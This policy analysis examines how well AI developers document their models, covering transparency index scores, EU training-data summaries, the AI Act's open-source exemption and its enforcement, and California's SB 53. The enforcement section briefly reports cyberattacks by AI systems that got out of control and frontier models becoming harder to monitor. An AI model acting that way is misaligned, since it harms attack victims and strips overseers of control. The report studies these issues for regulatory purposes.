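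The open-weight developers do best on basic facts such as the model's size and architecture, which anyone who downloads the model can find out. One of the 100 indicators is whether the weights are public, so part of the correlation between openness and transparency is built into the index.

These developers do much worse on risks and safeguards, which a minister would probably ask about first. Published weights partly make up for this, because outsiders can run their own tests. But testing reveals very little about where the training data came from or why the developer left something out, so documentation of open-weight models matters most on those points. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta each met only one of the five indicators on training data properties, by giving the data's size. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the data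 recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

None of the 13 companies disclosed how much their training data overlapped with the tests they reported, so readers can't tell how much leaked questions raised the scores.

IBM shows that a company can disclose far more. It met all 34 indicators on what went into its Granite model, and it was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for others to replicate it. It also let outsiders such as auditors see the data, and gave a cost of about $10 million for an earlier Granite model with 8 billion weights. But Granite is a long way from the frontier, and Wan and colleagues found that the developers whose models probably took the most computing power to train were also the most secretive about how much they used.

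### Did transparency fall in 2025?

The mean score was 58 in 2024, so it appears to have dropped by 17 points in a year. Much of that drop comes from changes to the index. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The researchers adapted 36 from earlier ones, wrote 55 new ones, and made several stricter. A company could previously earn a point for describing its model's abilities as vaguely as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

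The set of companies scored also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new in 2025 and averaged about 22. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell from about 55 to 49, a drop of 6 points compared with 17 for the overall average. Harder questions could account for some of that smaller drop.

A few companies clearly disclosed less than before. AI21 Labs reported in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, but in 2025 it gave no figure. OpenAI stopped naming its cloud provider. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

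No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the latest scores describe models that were flagships in May 2025. A more recent German project, *MÖVE* (2026), assessed the documentation of 39 models for use in the public sector. It used 21 questions drawn from the EU's AI Act, and the average score was 27 out of 42. The ten best-documented models all had open weights, and Apertus 70B scored highest with 38.

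The smaller Apertus model came second with only 32, although the same team released both models and wrote one training data summary for the two. Differences of a few points in these scores may not mean much.

### Grading the EU's training data summaries

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, using a template that the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin collects these summaries and grades them. The method comes from Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, who give each summary two scores:

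- **Transparency** is how clearly, completely, consistently and correctly the developer provides the information in the template.
- **Usefulness** is whether readers can find the summary, understand it and act on it. An author might want to know, for instance, whether a developer trained on her books.

An assessor answers up to 242 questions about the summary, giving 1 for a sufficient answer, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for an insufficient one. Each question has a weight from 1 to 25, depending on how much the information matters. According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* page, the score is:

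score = points earned ÷ points available × 100

Suppose a section had only two questions, with weights of 25 and 1. A developer who answered only the important question would score 25 ÷ 26, or 96%, and earn an A+, which requires at least 95%. Answering only the minor one would score 4% and earn an F, the grade for anything below 25%.

The usefulness score is a rare attempt to grade something close to comprehensibility. But the researchers judged usefulness themselves, with one scoring each summary and another checking the result, and they did not test the summaries on authors or officials. They also assumed the information was true unless the summary contradicted itself, because outsiders usually can't check it against the data.

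#### A worked example

Bielik is an open-weight Polish language model from a project called SpeakLeash, which built it by fine-tuning a Mistral model. These are the scores for its summary, leaving out two sections that had no usefulness score:

| Section | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| The document itself | 89% | 84% |
| General information | 87% | 94% |
| Public datasets | 87% | 100% |
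| Data collected from websites | 84% | 51% |
| Synthetic and other data | 100% | 100% |
| Data processing | 99% | 71% |
| Overall | 88% (B+) | 71% (C+) |

SpeakLeash followed the template and in places went beyond it, for example by mentioning that it had used Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. It lost points for referring readers to research papers for details of its public datasets instead of listing them. The widest gap is in the section on data collected from websites, where SpeakLeash provided most of the information the template asks for but earned only half the points for making it usable. A Polish newspaper that wanted to know whether its articles were in the training data would need that section most.

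A high score does not always mean that a reader learns much. Bria AI scored 87% for transparency and 95% for usefulness partly because it trained only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data.

Microsoft's open-weight Phi-4 came last, with 33% and 25%. Microsoft answered a question about whether it had trained on public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Blankvoort and colleagues were unsure whether Microsoft meant the file as its official summary, because it lacked the official title.

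### From five summaries to eighty

| When | Summaries found | Summaries graded | Models with no summary found |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 5 (including Microsoft's file) | 5 | Not counted |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 38 | 20 |
| Later in 2026 | 80 | 64 | 46 |

In January, the researchers found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Most large developers published theirs only shortly before enforcement began on 2 August, or after it had begun.

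Many of these summaries were vague. According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), typical grades were C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. Most developers said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which version, so nobody can look up which pages were in it. No developer listed the websites it had collected text from, although the template calls for them. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter out illegal content, which leaves readers unsure whether it did. The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI, for example, put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation.

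In the latest grades on the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page, 40 of the 64 graded summaries have a lower grade for usefulness than for transparency, and only 9 have a higher one. So developers are usually better at filling in the template than at giving readers useful information.

The lab does not label models as open or closed, but the status of these well-known ones is clear:

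| Release | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully open | Apertus 1.5 | B+ | A+ |
| Open-weight | Nvidia Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Open-weight | Google Gemma 4 | C+ | C |
| Open-weight | Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| Open-weight | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Open-weight | Microsoft Phi-4 | D | F |
| Closed | Google Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| Closed | OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
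| Closed | xAI Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Closed | Anthropic Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |

The open-weight models in the table vary more in their grades than the closed ones but are not clearly better documented. Google's Gemma 4, which has public weights, got the same grades as its Gemini 3 Pro, which does not. Apertus did much better, as might be expected from a team that had decided to publish its data sources. Its grades may still change, because the lab's separate page for *Apertus v1.5* shows a C and a C+.

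The lab's page omits several of the most capable open-weight models. It lists no summary from Moonshot AI, Z.ai or Alibaba and does not include their models among the 46 without summaries, so that figure may be too low.

IBM and Writer are the top two companies in the transparency index, but the lab could not find summaries for IBM's Granite 4 models or for Palmyra X5, the Writer model that scored 72. The lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary and may have overlooked some documents. Even so, a company can answer nearly all of one group's questions without publishing a document that another group considers mandatory.

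### Does releasing weights lead to better documentation?

The correlation in the index does not show that releasing weights makes a company more transparent. Companies that favor disclosure may do both. IBM and AI21 Labs also sell mainly to other businesses, which take on some of the risk when they build a product on a model and so have reason to ask how it was made. Writer sells to businesses too, and it came second with a closed model. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, and the rest averaged 29, a much larger gap than the one between open-weight and closed developers.

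A better test is to follow the same company over time. Meta kept the weights of its flagship model public, and its score fell from 60 to 31. Mistral was scored on an open-weight model in 2024 and a closed one in 2025, and its score fell from 55 to 18. AI21 Labs moved from a closed model to an open-weight one, and its score fell slightly. Three companies are too few to show whether releasing weights by itself improves documentation, especially when the questions changed, but their scores don't suggest that it does.

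A government that wants good documentation should therefore ask for it directly rather than assume it will come with the weights. IBM's score suggests that developers can provide it, at least for small models.

### Nobody has tested the documents on readers

Even a perfect score in the index would show only that a company disclosed the information. Earlier editions covered whether laypeople could understand a company's account of its risks, but none of the 2025 definitions mentions lay readers. Wan and colleagues observe that almost all of IBM's answers copy the format of the examples they sent to companies. That makes the answers easy to score and compare, but nobody has checked whether regulators make better decisions about Granite after reading them than they make about R1 after reading DeepSeek's papers.

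## Does the law treat publishing weights as enough transparency?

European Union law accepts published weights in place of some documents, for some models. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer who releases a model under a free licence can skip the technical documentation that regulators could otherwise demand, but must still publish a summary of the training data. The developer loses this exemption if the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls "systemic risk", so the open-weight models nearest the frontier may well have to meet the same rules as closed ones. California's main AI safety law has no such exemption.

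### What an open-source developer can skip

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, apply to the "provider", usually the developer. The Commission's page on *Article 53* lists four main duties. A provider must:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and test results, and give it to regulators who ask;
- give documentation to companies that want to build products on the model, so that they have "a good understanding" of its capabilities and limitations;
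- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content.

Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains which duties fall away for free and open-source models, and which ones come back for models with systemic risk:

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
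|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluating the model, reducing risks, reporting serious incidents, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

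Lawmakers gave their reasons in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain its purpose. Under Recital 102 (reproduced on ai-act-law.eu), open-source models "should be considered to ensure high levels of transparency and openness" if their weights, architecture and usage information are public. But lawmakers acknowledge in *Recital 104* (European Commission) that such a release "does not necessarily reveal substantial information on the data set" or show how the developer complied with copyright law, so open-source providers must still provide the summary and the copyright policy.

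The same reasoning applies to much of the information that the exemption lets developers withhold. Nobody can tell from a model's weights which tests the developer ran, what went wrong in them or how much energy the training used. Lawmakers still required exempt developers to disclose information about training data, perhaps because authors and publishers needed it to defend their rights, but did not require them to disclose test results.

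The public loses less from this than it might seem, because a closed developer gives its technical documentation to regulators in confidence, and a journalist or councillor would not see it anyway. The regulators and the companies that build on the model are the ones who go without the documentation.

### The conditions for the exemption

The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain who qualifies. They don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will use them when it enforces the rules. To qualify, a provider has to meet conditions on licensing, monetisation and the information it publishes.

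The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. It doesn't qualify if it allows only research use, bans redistribution or requires large users to get a separate licence. Llama 2's licence wouldn't qualify because it has special terms for very large companies. A provider may ask for credit and may require anyone who redistributes the model to use the same terms. It may also forbid some dangerous uses, if the restrictions are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular groups. Whether Apertus qualifies would depend on what its acceptable-use policy forbids.

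The provider also can't charge for the model. The Commission counts some indirect charges, such as requiring users to buy support contracts or offering the model only on the provider's own website with advertisements. In most cases, it also treats collecting users' personal data as payment. But a company can give away the weights and sell optional services alongside them.

Finally, the provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The usage information must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, capabilities, limitations and technical requirements. So a company that builds on an open model should still get a basic description of what the model can and can't do. The Commission sets no minimum length, so a provider might try to meet the requirement with a short paragraph.

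All this information must be clear and specific enough for people to access, use, modify and distribute the model. That list omits studying the model, which is one of the freedoms in the Open Source Initiative's definition. The Commission's conditions therefore mainly test openness rather than transparency or comprehensibility.

### Would a frontier open-weight model qualify?

An open-source model loses the exemption if it poses systemic risk, which the Act defines as a risk specific to the most advanced models that could significantly affect the EU market. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers often estimate the number with a rule of thumb:

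operations ≈ 6 × weights used for each token × training tokens

For the larger Olmo 3 model, this is 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴. The same sum for three models discussed earlier gives:

| Model | Weights used for each token | Training tokens | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (larger model) | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | About 11% |
| Apertus 1.5 (larger model) | 70 billion | 17 trillion | About 71% |
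| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 34 trillion | 100% |

V4 Pro would reach the threshold if it were trained on 34 trillion tokens, which is not the amount DeepSeek used. That is twice what the Apertus team used and well within reach of a large company. The threshold is cumulative, so later stages of training can count too.

So the two fully open models, which come with far more documentation than the exemption requires, appear to fall below the threshold, while V4 Pro could be above or below it. If V4 Pro is below it and has a licence as permissive as R1's, DeepSeek could qualify for the exemption. Selling online access to its models wouldn't disqualify DeepSeek, as long as people can download the weights for free.

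The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It would have a reasonable case for designating Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which ranks close to the best closed models. A model that matches the best closed models should therefore not keep the exemption for long, but one six or eight months behind might keep it.

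A provider above the threshold can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones. Some developers could then have to argue against their own performance claims. For example, DeepSeek's figures put V4 Pro closer to the frontier than CAISI's tests did. If V4 Pro turned out to be above the threshold, DeepSeek would have good reason to endorse CAISI's results over its own when dealing with the Commission.

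Using computing power to decide who is exempt creates a practical problem. People who download a model can count its weights, but to estimate the computing power used to train it, they also need the number of training tokens, which they can't tell from the files. Technical documentation would cover the computing power, but an exempt provider doesn't have to write any. The Commission may therefore have to ask the developer for this information.

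Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm WSGR. R1 is one of these models, so DeepSeek does not yet have to publish even a summary of R1's training data.

The other gap concerns people who modify open models. The Commission normally treats them as new providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. For a model of V4 Pro's size that had just reached the threshold, that would mean training on another 11 trillion tokens, almost twice Olmo 3's whole training mix. A hospital that fine-tunes an open model on its own records will use a tiny fraction of that, so these rules would not require it to document the change, even though fine-tuning can weaken the model's safeguards.

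### Why powerful models lose it

Besides supplying information, the provider of a model with systemic risk has to test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. Publishing the weights fulfils none of these duties. It lets other people test the model, but criminals may have the weights before that testing starts.

The Commission can also ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said in September 2026 that this was an option "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A company could switch off access to a closed model the same day, but it could not recall copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. So the Commission has a stronger reason to demand tests before release when a developer plans to publish the weights.

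### What the Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. It has three main powers:

- Under *Article 91*, it can demand a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance.
- Under *Article 92*, it can evaluate a model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including source code.
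- Under *Article 93*, it can ask the provider to comply, reduce serious risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An open-source provider is not exempt from the duty to cooperate. It may have no technical documentation to hand over, but the Commission could presumably use its power to request "any additional information" to check whether the provider qualifies for the open-source exemption.

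A more detailed regulation, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), lists six kinds of access that the Commission may request for an evaluation. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). A typical open-weight release already provides some of them:

| Access the Commission can request | Does an open-weight release provide it? |
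|---|---|
| A software interface for sending requests to the model | Yes, because anyone can set one up |
| The weights | Yes |
| Inspecting and changing the system's state during use | Yes, on a tester's own machines |
| Source code | Usually only the code for running the model |
| Internal access | No |
| The infrastructure that hosts the model | No |

The Commission can ask for as much access as the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. A regulator that has downloaded the weights doesn't need the power to stop logging, because it can run the tests on its own computers.

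The list makes it hard to argue that published weights are all a regulator needs. The Commission wrote it for closed models too, so it doesn't show that every evaluation of an open model requires more than the weights, but some clearly would. Many people use open-weight models through the developer's own website, which may add filters or instructions that are not in the download. The Commission would need access to the developer's system to see how that version behaves. To check whether a developer removed dangerous text before training, it would probably need the code and records from that process.

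### How the Commission has used its powers

So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their additional duties.

Two days later, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside testers and how they monitor use. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including some that had not published a training data summary or had ignored informal questions. The Commission did not name the companies, so it is unclear how many release open-weight models. But the duties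 it was enforcing also apply to open-source providers, and at the time outside researchers could not find summaries from several well-known open-weight developers.

dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that in October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by AI systems that had got out of control. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, adds that the Commission had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, and that legal experts disagreed about whether the Act covered the incidents. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission later asked for more details, including how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

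Many of these questions would be just as necessary if the models had open weights. The weights would help outsiders investigate how a model behaves, but would not show how many incidents had occurred or what the company had done about them.

Uuk also describes a November open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to follow up its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They wanted the EU to be able to verify what companies declare, such as their computing power and test results. Open weights help check the test results, because anyone with the right equipment can repeat a test, but checking the computing power still requires the company's records.

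The AI Office may not have enough people to do much of this. Agence Europe reported before the powers took effect that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a recommendation that the Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

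The office also prefers to settle matters in "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and to use its formal powers only when these aren't enough, as it explains in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. This may fix problems faster than a legal case would. But if the results stay private, the public has to trust that the office asked the right questions.

### California's rules

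California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report on it, including its intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments.

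These duties still apply when a developer publishes the weights. The law covers making a model available for others to use, modify or copy, which includes offering it for download. Publication does change one part of the plan. The company must explain how it protects *unreleased* weights from theft, so it no longer has to cover weights it has published.

SB 53 probably covers fewer open-weight models than the EU's rules do. A model of V4 Pro's size would need about 340 trillion training tokens to reach the California threshold. But a developer that reaches it must publish the required documents, whereas much of what the EU requires goes only to regulators or business customers.

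A separate California law, AB 2013, is closer to the EU's summary requirement. As passed in 2024, it requires developers of generative AI to post a description of their training data when they make a system available to Californians, whether or not they charge for it, and it has no general exemption for open-source models. California and the EU therefore both require information about training data even when the developer gives the model away.

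### Is the exemption justified?

The exemption helps people who might otherwise not release a model. A university team that gives away a small model may have no money for lawyers or an EU representative. Other researchers can still download the model, test it and improve it. The exemption also rewards developers for choosing a free licence, since a company that restricts large users or commercial use doesn't qualify. And it lets a small AI Office concentrate on the models most likely to cause serious harm.

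But developers of any size can qualify. Microsoft or Google could release a model below the threshold and skip the same documents as a university, although either could easily afford to write them.

The argument from outside scrutiny also depends on someone actually testing the model. Governments have tested DeepSeek's and Moonshot AI's models in detail, but those models are famous. A company might build a tool for sorting job applications on a lesser-known open model that nobody has independently tested. The company would have to find the model's weaknesses itself, with only the basic usage information to help.

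Such a company would have little recourse. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets companies that build on a model report breaches of the rules, but missing documentation isn't a breach if the provider never had to write it.

Excusing small teams from the full paperwork is reasonable, but the case for excusing large companies is weak. The exemption would work better if every provider had to publish a page or two on how much computing power it used, which tests it ran and what the model did badly. Developers should already know most of this from training and testing the model, so even a university team could probably write it in a few days.

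## What would the energy checklist ask of a frontier AI release?

Most of the energy checklist's 20 criteria apply to an AI model with little change, and DeepSeek's documents for V4 Pro touch on all but one of them, but few of the answers are complete. The checklist also has no questions about safeguards, changes after release or uses the developer cannot see.

The comparison below is an original exercise, not a published assessment. It takes the criteria that Cao and colleagues wrote for energy scenario studies and applies them to V4 Pro. No second assessor has checked the judgements, and DeepSeek has not had a chance to respond to them. They cover three documents:

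- the technical report by DeepSeek, which runs to nearly 60 pages ("report" in the tables);
- an eight-page document that DeepSeek calls a model card ("card");
- the page where DeepSeek offers the weights for download on Hugging Face.

Other documents, such as a training data summary for the EU, could fill some of the gaps.

### Criteria that carry over

Fourteen of the criteria need little or no rewriting.

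| Energy criterion | AI equivalent | Where DeepSeek answers it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors and institution | The same | Report, pp. 54–55 | Nothing obvious |
| Aim and funding | Why the developer built the model, and who paid | Report, p. 4: to process very long texts cheaply | Funding |
| Key terms | The same | Report, as each term comes up | A glossary |
| Data sources | Where the training data came from | Report, p. 24: maths, code, web pages, long documents. Card, pp. 7–8: public and licensed data, perhaps some user input | Names of datasets, and how much came from each |
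| Pre-processing | How the developer filtered the data | Report, p. 24: removed mass-produced web text. Card, p. 7: screened out personal information | How much text each filter removed |
| Assumptions behind changes to the data | Why the developer dropped or favoured some text | Report, p. 24: machine-made text can harm training; scientific papers got priority | How these choices changed the model |
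| Fact sheet | Size, inputs, licence, computing power | Card, pp. 2–6 | Total computing power and energy |
| Strengths and weaknesses | The same | Report, pp. 41–45 | Uses to avoid |
| Documentation | The same | The report, and code for running the model | Full training code and data |
| Access to outputs | The model's answers in tests | Report, pp. 43 and 56: a few samples | Most answers, and the questions in private tests |
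| Validation | Behavioural tests of ability and safety | Report, pp. 27–28 and 36–44 | A section on safety |
| Post-processing | How answers became scores | Report, p. 36: a detailed account for programming contests | How many people judged the office tasks |
| Sensitivity analysis | Scores under different settings | Report, p. 39 | The effect of rewording questions or fine-tuning the model |
| Communicating uncertainty | Margins of error | Report, p. 28: treats gaps of up to 0.3 points as ties in one comparison | Margins for the main results |

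The sensitivity analysis is the best part. V4 Pro has three reasoning modes, which differ in how much the model writes out before it answers, and DeepSeek tested all three. On a maths contest, it scored 32% in the fastest mode and 95% in the slowest. On SWE-Bench Verified, the software test, the scores were 74% and 81%. A ministry that chose the fastest mode to save money would get a model that is much weaker at maths but only slightly weaker at programming.

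DeepSeek is less careful about uncertainty. It asked people to compare V4 Pro with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on 30 office tasks in Chinese, without telling them which model had produced which answer. V4 Pro won or tied 63% of the time, and DeepSeek concluded that it "outperforms" Opus. If each task counted once, the usual margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.63 × 0.37 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.17

So the true figure, which includes ties, could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 80%. In a private programming test, also with 30 tasks, V4 Pro scored 67% and Opus 4.5 scored 70%, a difference of one task.

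DeepSeek admits weaknesses, but they are hard to find. The formal list of limitations mostly covers the complexity of the model's design. A ministry that wanted to summarise thousands of letters from the public would care more about the statement on page 43 that V4 Pro is weaker at condensing long texts.

The missing total for computing power has legal consequences. The report gives 33 trillion training tokens for V4 Pro, so the EU's rule of thumb gives:

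6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

That is 97% of the threshold above which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, and it covers only the main stage of training. DeepSeek then trained more than ten specialist models and combined their skills in the final model, which could easily have used the remaining 3%. DeepSeek does not appear to say how much computing power this took, so an outsider cannot tell from these documents whether V4 Pro is over the threshold and would lose the open-source exemption.

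Another developer might do better on some rows and worse on others. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* has unusually thorough notes on testing. For example, the developer says which scores it took from other organisations and warns that one rival's result may be too low because the rival's service used a fallback on 35% of the tasks. But the card has no section on training data or safety, although it links to a fuller report.

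### Criteria that need rewriting

The other six criteria assume that the reader has a study of possible futures, so they need a new question for AI.

| Energy criterion | Question for an AI developer | Where DeepSeek answers it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying uncertain factors | What about the model can you not predict or explain? | Report, p. 26: two methods keep training stable, but DeepSeek does not fully understand why | Unknowns about how the model behaves in use |
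| Dealing with uncertain factors | How did you allow for chance and changing conditions in tests? | Report, p. 36: 32 attempts at each programming problem | The number of attempts in most other tests |
| Storyline and normative assumptions | Who did you expect to use the model, and what did you train it to treat as a good answer? | Card, p. 6: everyday questions and general agent tasks | The standards for a good answer |
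| Links between models | What did each stage of training take in and pass on? | Report, pp. 28–33 | How much each specialist model counted |
| Robustness | Do independent testers get the same results? | Nowhere | Any outside results |
| From results to recommendations | How do the scores support your claims? | Report, pp. 5 and 44 | The calculation behind the claimed lag |

The developer of an AI model makes assumptions about what people will want from it and what counts as a good answer, even though an AI release does not describe a possible future as an energy storyline does. Some of these assumptions are value judgements, as in an energy model.

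One of these judgements is in the formula that DeepSeek used to combine its specialists. It had trained each one for a particular field, such as maths or coding, and then trained a single model to imitate them all. In simplified form, training minimised:

k₁ × (difference from specialist 1) + k₂ × (difference from specialist 2) + …

DeepSeek writes that the multipliers (k₁, k₂ and so on) typically depend on each specialist's "relative importance", but it does not give their values. An invented case with two specialists shows why they matter:

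| Version of the final model | Difference from maths specialist | Difference from writing specialist | Total if k = 0.7 for maths, 0.3 for writing | Total if k = 0.4 for maths, 0.6 for writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 4.1 | 3.2 |

Training would favour version A with the first set of multipliers and version B with the second. The formula has the same structure as the objective in the town's energy model, where the multipliers were the prices of gas and wind. But the council can look up and dispute a price, while DeepSeek chooses how important maths is compared with writing.

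DeepSeek also had to define a good answer to questions that a computer can't mark, such as a request for advice. It wrote rubrics and trained the model to grade its own attempts against them, with little human marking. The rubrics are the closest thing V4 Pro has to a list of normative assumptions. An official who wanted to know whether DeepSeek had rewarded cautious or confident medical answers would need to read them, but the report doesn't include them. Developers can at least state their aims, as the Apertus team did in its published charter.

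The checklist's robustness item needs rewriting for AI because comparing models shows something different there. If the wind farm is the best option in five different energy models, that result probably does not depend on the quirks of one of them. When DeepSeek compares V4 Pro's scores with those of Opus 4.6, readers learn which model did better, but not whether either score is reliable. A second organisation can check a score's reliability by testing the same model, as CAISI did.

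The last row of the table concerns claims that go beyond the scores. DeepSeek wrote that V4 Pro's reasoning was about three to six months behind the best models, but didn't explain how it worked this out. It also asked 85 of its own developers and researchers whether V4 Pro was ready to be their main coding model; 52% said yes, 39% leaned towards yes and fewer than 9% said no. The survey is useful feedback for the company but weak evidence for anyone else, because employees have reasons to favour their own company's model.

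### What AI needs in addition

An energy study is usually finished by the time it is published, but DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April as a preview. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* page describes a later official release that replaces the preview and adds a component for generating text faster. In the model card for that release, DeepSeek recommends slightly different settings for agent tasks and appears to cite the same technical report. An official who reads CAISI's evaluation of the April model can't assume that the results hold for the newer one.

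Developers also do not know how people will use a model, whereas energy researchers know which question their study is meant to answer, even if somebody later misuses the result. Tse and colleagues point out that once a developer has published weights, it can no longer see who is running the model or trace a harmful use to its source. The same file might end up in a hospital, a bank or a hobby project. If the developer fixes a serious flaw, the fix helps only those who choose to install it.

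Safeguards are the largest omission from the energy checklist, because people don't use energy models to get dangerous information, such as how to make a toxin. They are also the largest gap in DeepSeek's documents. The technical report's contents list has no section on safety. The card has a row for the acceptable-use policy, but for people who download the model, it lists only the MIT License, a standard software licence that doesn't limit what they use the model for.

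Three additional questions would cover most of this:

- Which version do these answers describe, what has changed since the previous one, and which tests did you repeat?
- Which uses did you test, which did you leave untested, and how will you tell people about a serious flaw?
- Which requests should the model refuse, how often does it refuse them, and how much fine-tuning does it take to stop it refusing?

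A developer cannot list uses it has not thought of, just as the consultants in the invented region could not list the power lines. But the developer can list what it tested, so a hospital or a bank can see if the tests left out work like theirs.

### How existing AI documents compare

AI developers already have several templates of their own. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposed that model cards include ethical concerns and results for different groups of people. Model cards have since drifted from this. DeepSeek's page on Hugging Face, for example, consists mostly of test scores and instructions for running the model.

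The EU's Model Documentation Form is part of the voluntary code of practice that developers can sign to help show they comply with the AI Act. It covers the model's design, licence and uses, the training process and data, and the computing power and energy used. The form marks each item for the AI Office, for national authorities or for companies that build on the model. DeepSeek's eight-page card has similar headings for the model's properties, distribution and use, but none for computing power or energy.

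STREAM, which researchers proposed in 2025, is a standard for reporting tests of dangerous abilities, starting with chemical and biological ones. Developers who follow it explain why a test is relevant to a real threat, how they graded it, how hard they tried to bring out the model's full ability, how people did on the same test, and what they concluded. Japan's first test of GLM-5.3, which made a very capable model look nearly harmless, shows why the effort to bring out full ability matters.

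| Document | Main readers | Most useful for | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy checklist | Experts | Following a study from its data to its advice | Safeguards and later changes |
| Model card | Developers choosing a model, in practice | Intended uses and limits | Quality varies a great deal |
| Model Documentation Form | Regulators and companies building on the model | Data, computing power and energy | The public may never see it |
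| STREAM | Experts judging safety tests | How testers reached a conclusion | Everything other than tests |
| Statement of assumptions and deficiencies | Everyone, including policymakers | What would change the conclusion | Authors can't list what they have not noticed |

Lombardi and colleagues proposed the statement for energy models, and it is the only one of these documents that suits a minister with just a few minutes to read. The form is also for public officials, but those with the technical skills to use it. AI developers could add a statement to any of the other documents.

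### How well current practice serves each group

For *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people how well current transparency practices for generative AI met their needs. They were 250 users, 94 people who build AI products ("builders") and 56 who work or advise on AI policy.

| | Users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said current practices reflect their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |
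| Knew of model cards | 32% | 76% | 70% |
| Knew of system cards, which describe a whole AI product | 29% | 73% | 68% |
| Average gap between importance and availability, in points | 35 | 17 | 22 |

The researchers calculated the gap using 13 kinds of information, such as sources, privacy policies and independent audits. They converted people's importance ratings to a scale from 0 to 100 and subtracted the percentage who said an AI tool they used provided the information. All three groups thought the information was important. The gaps differed mainly because users were less likely to say they could get it.

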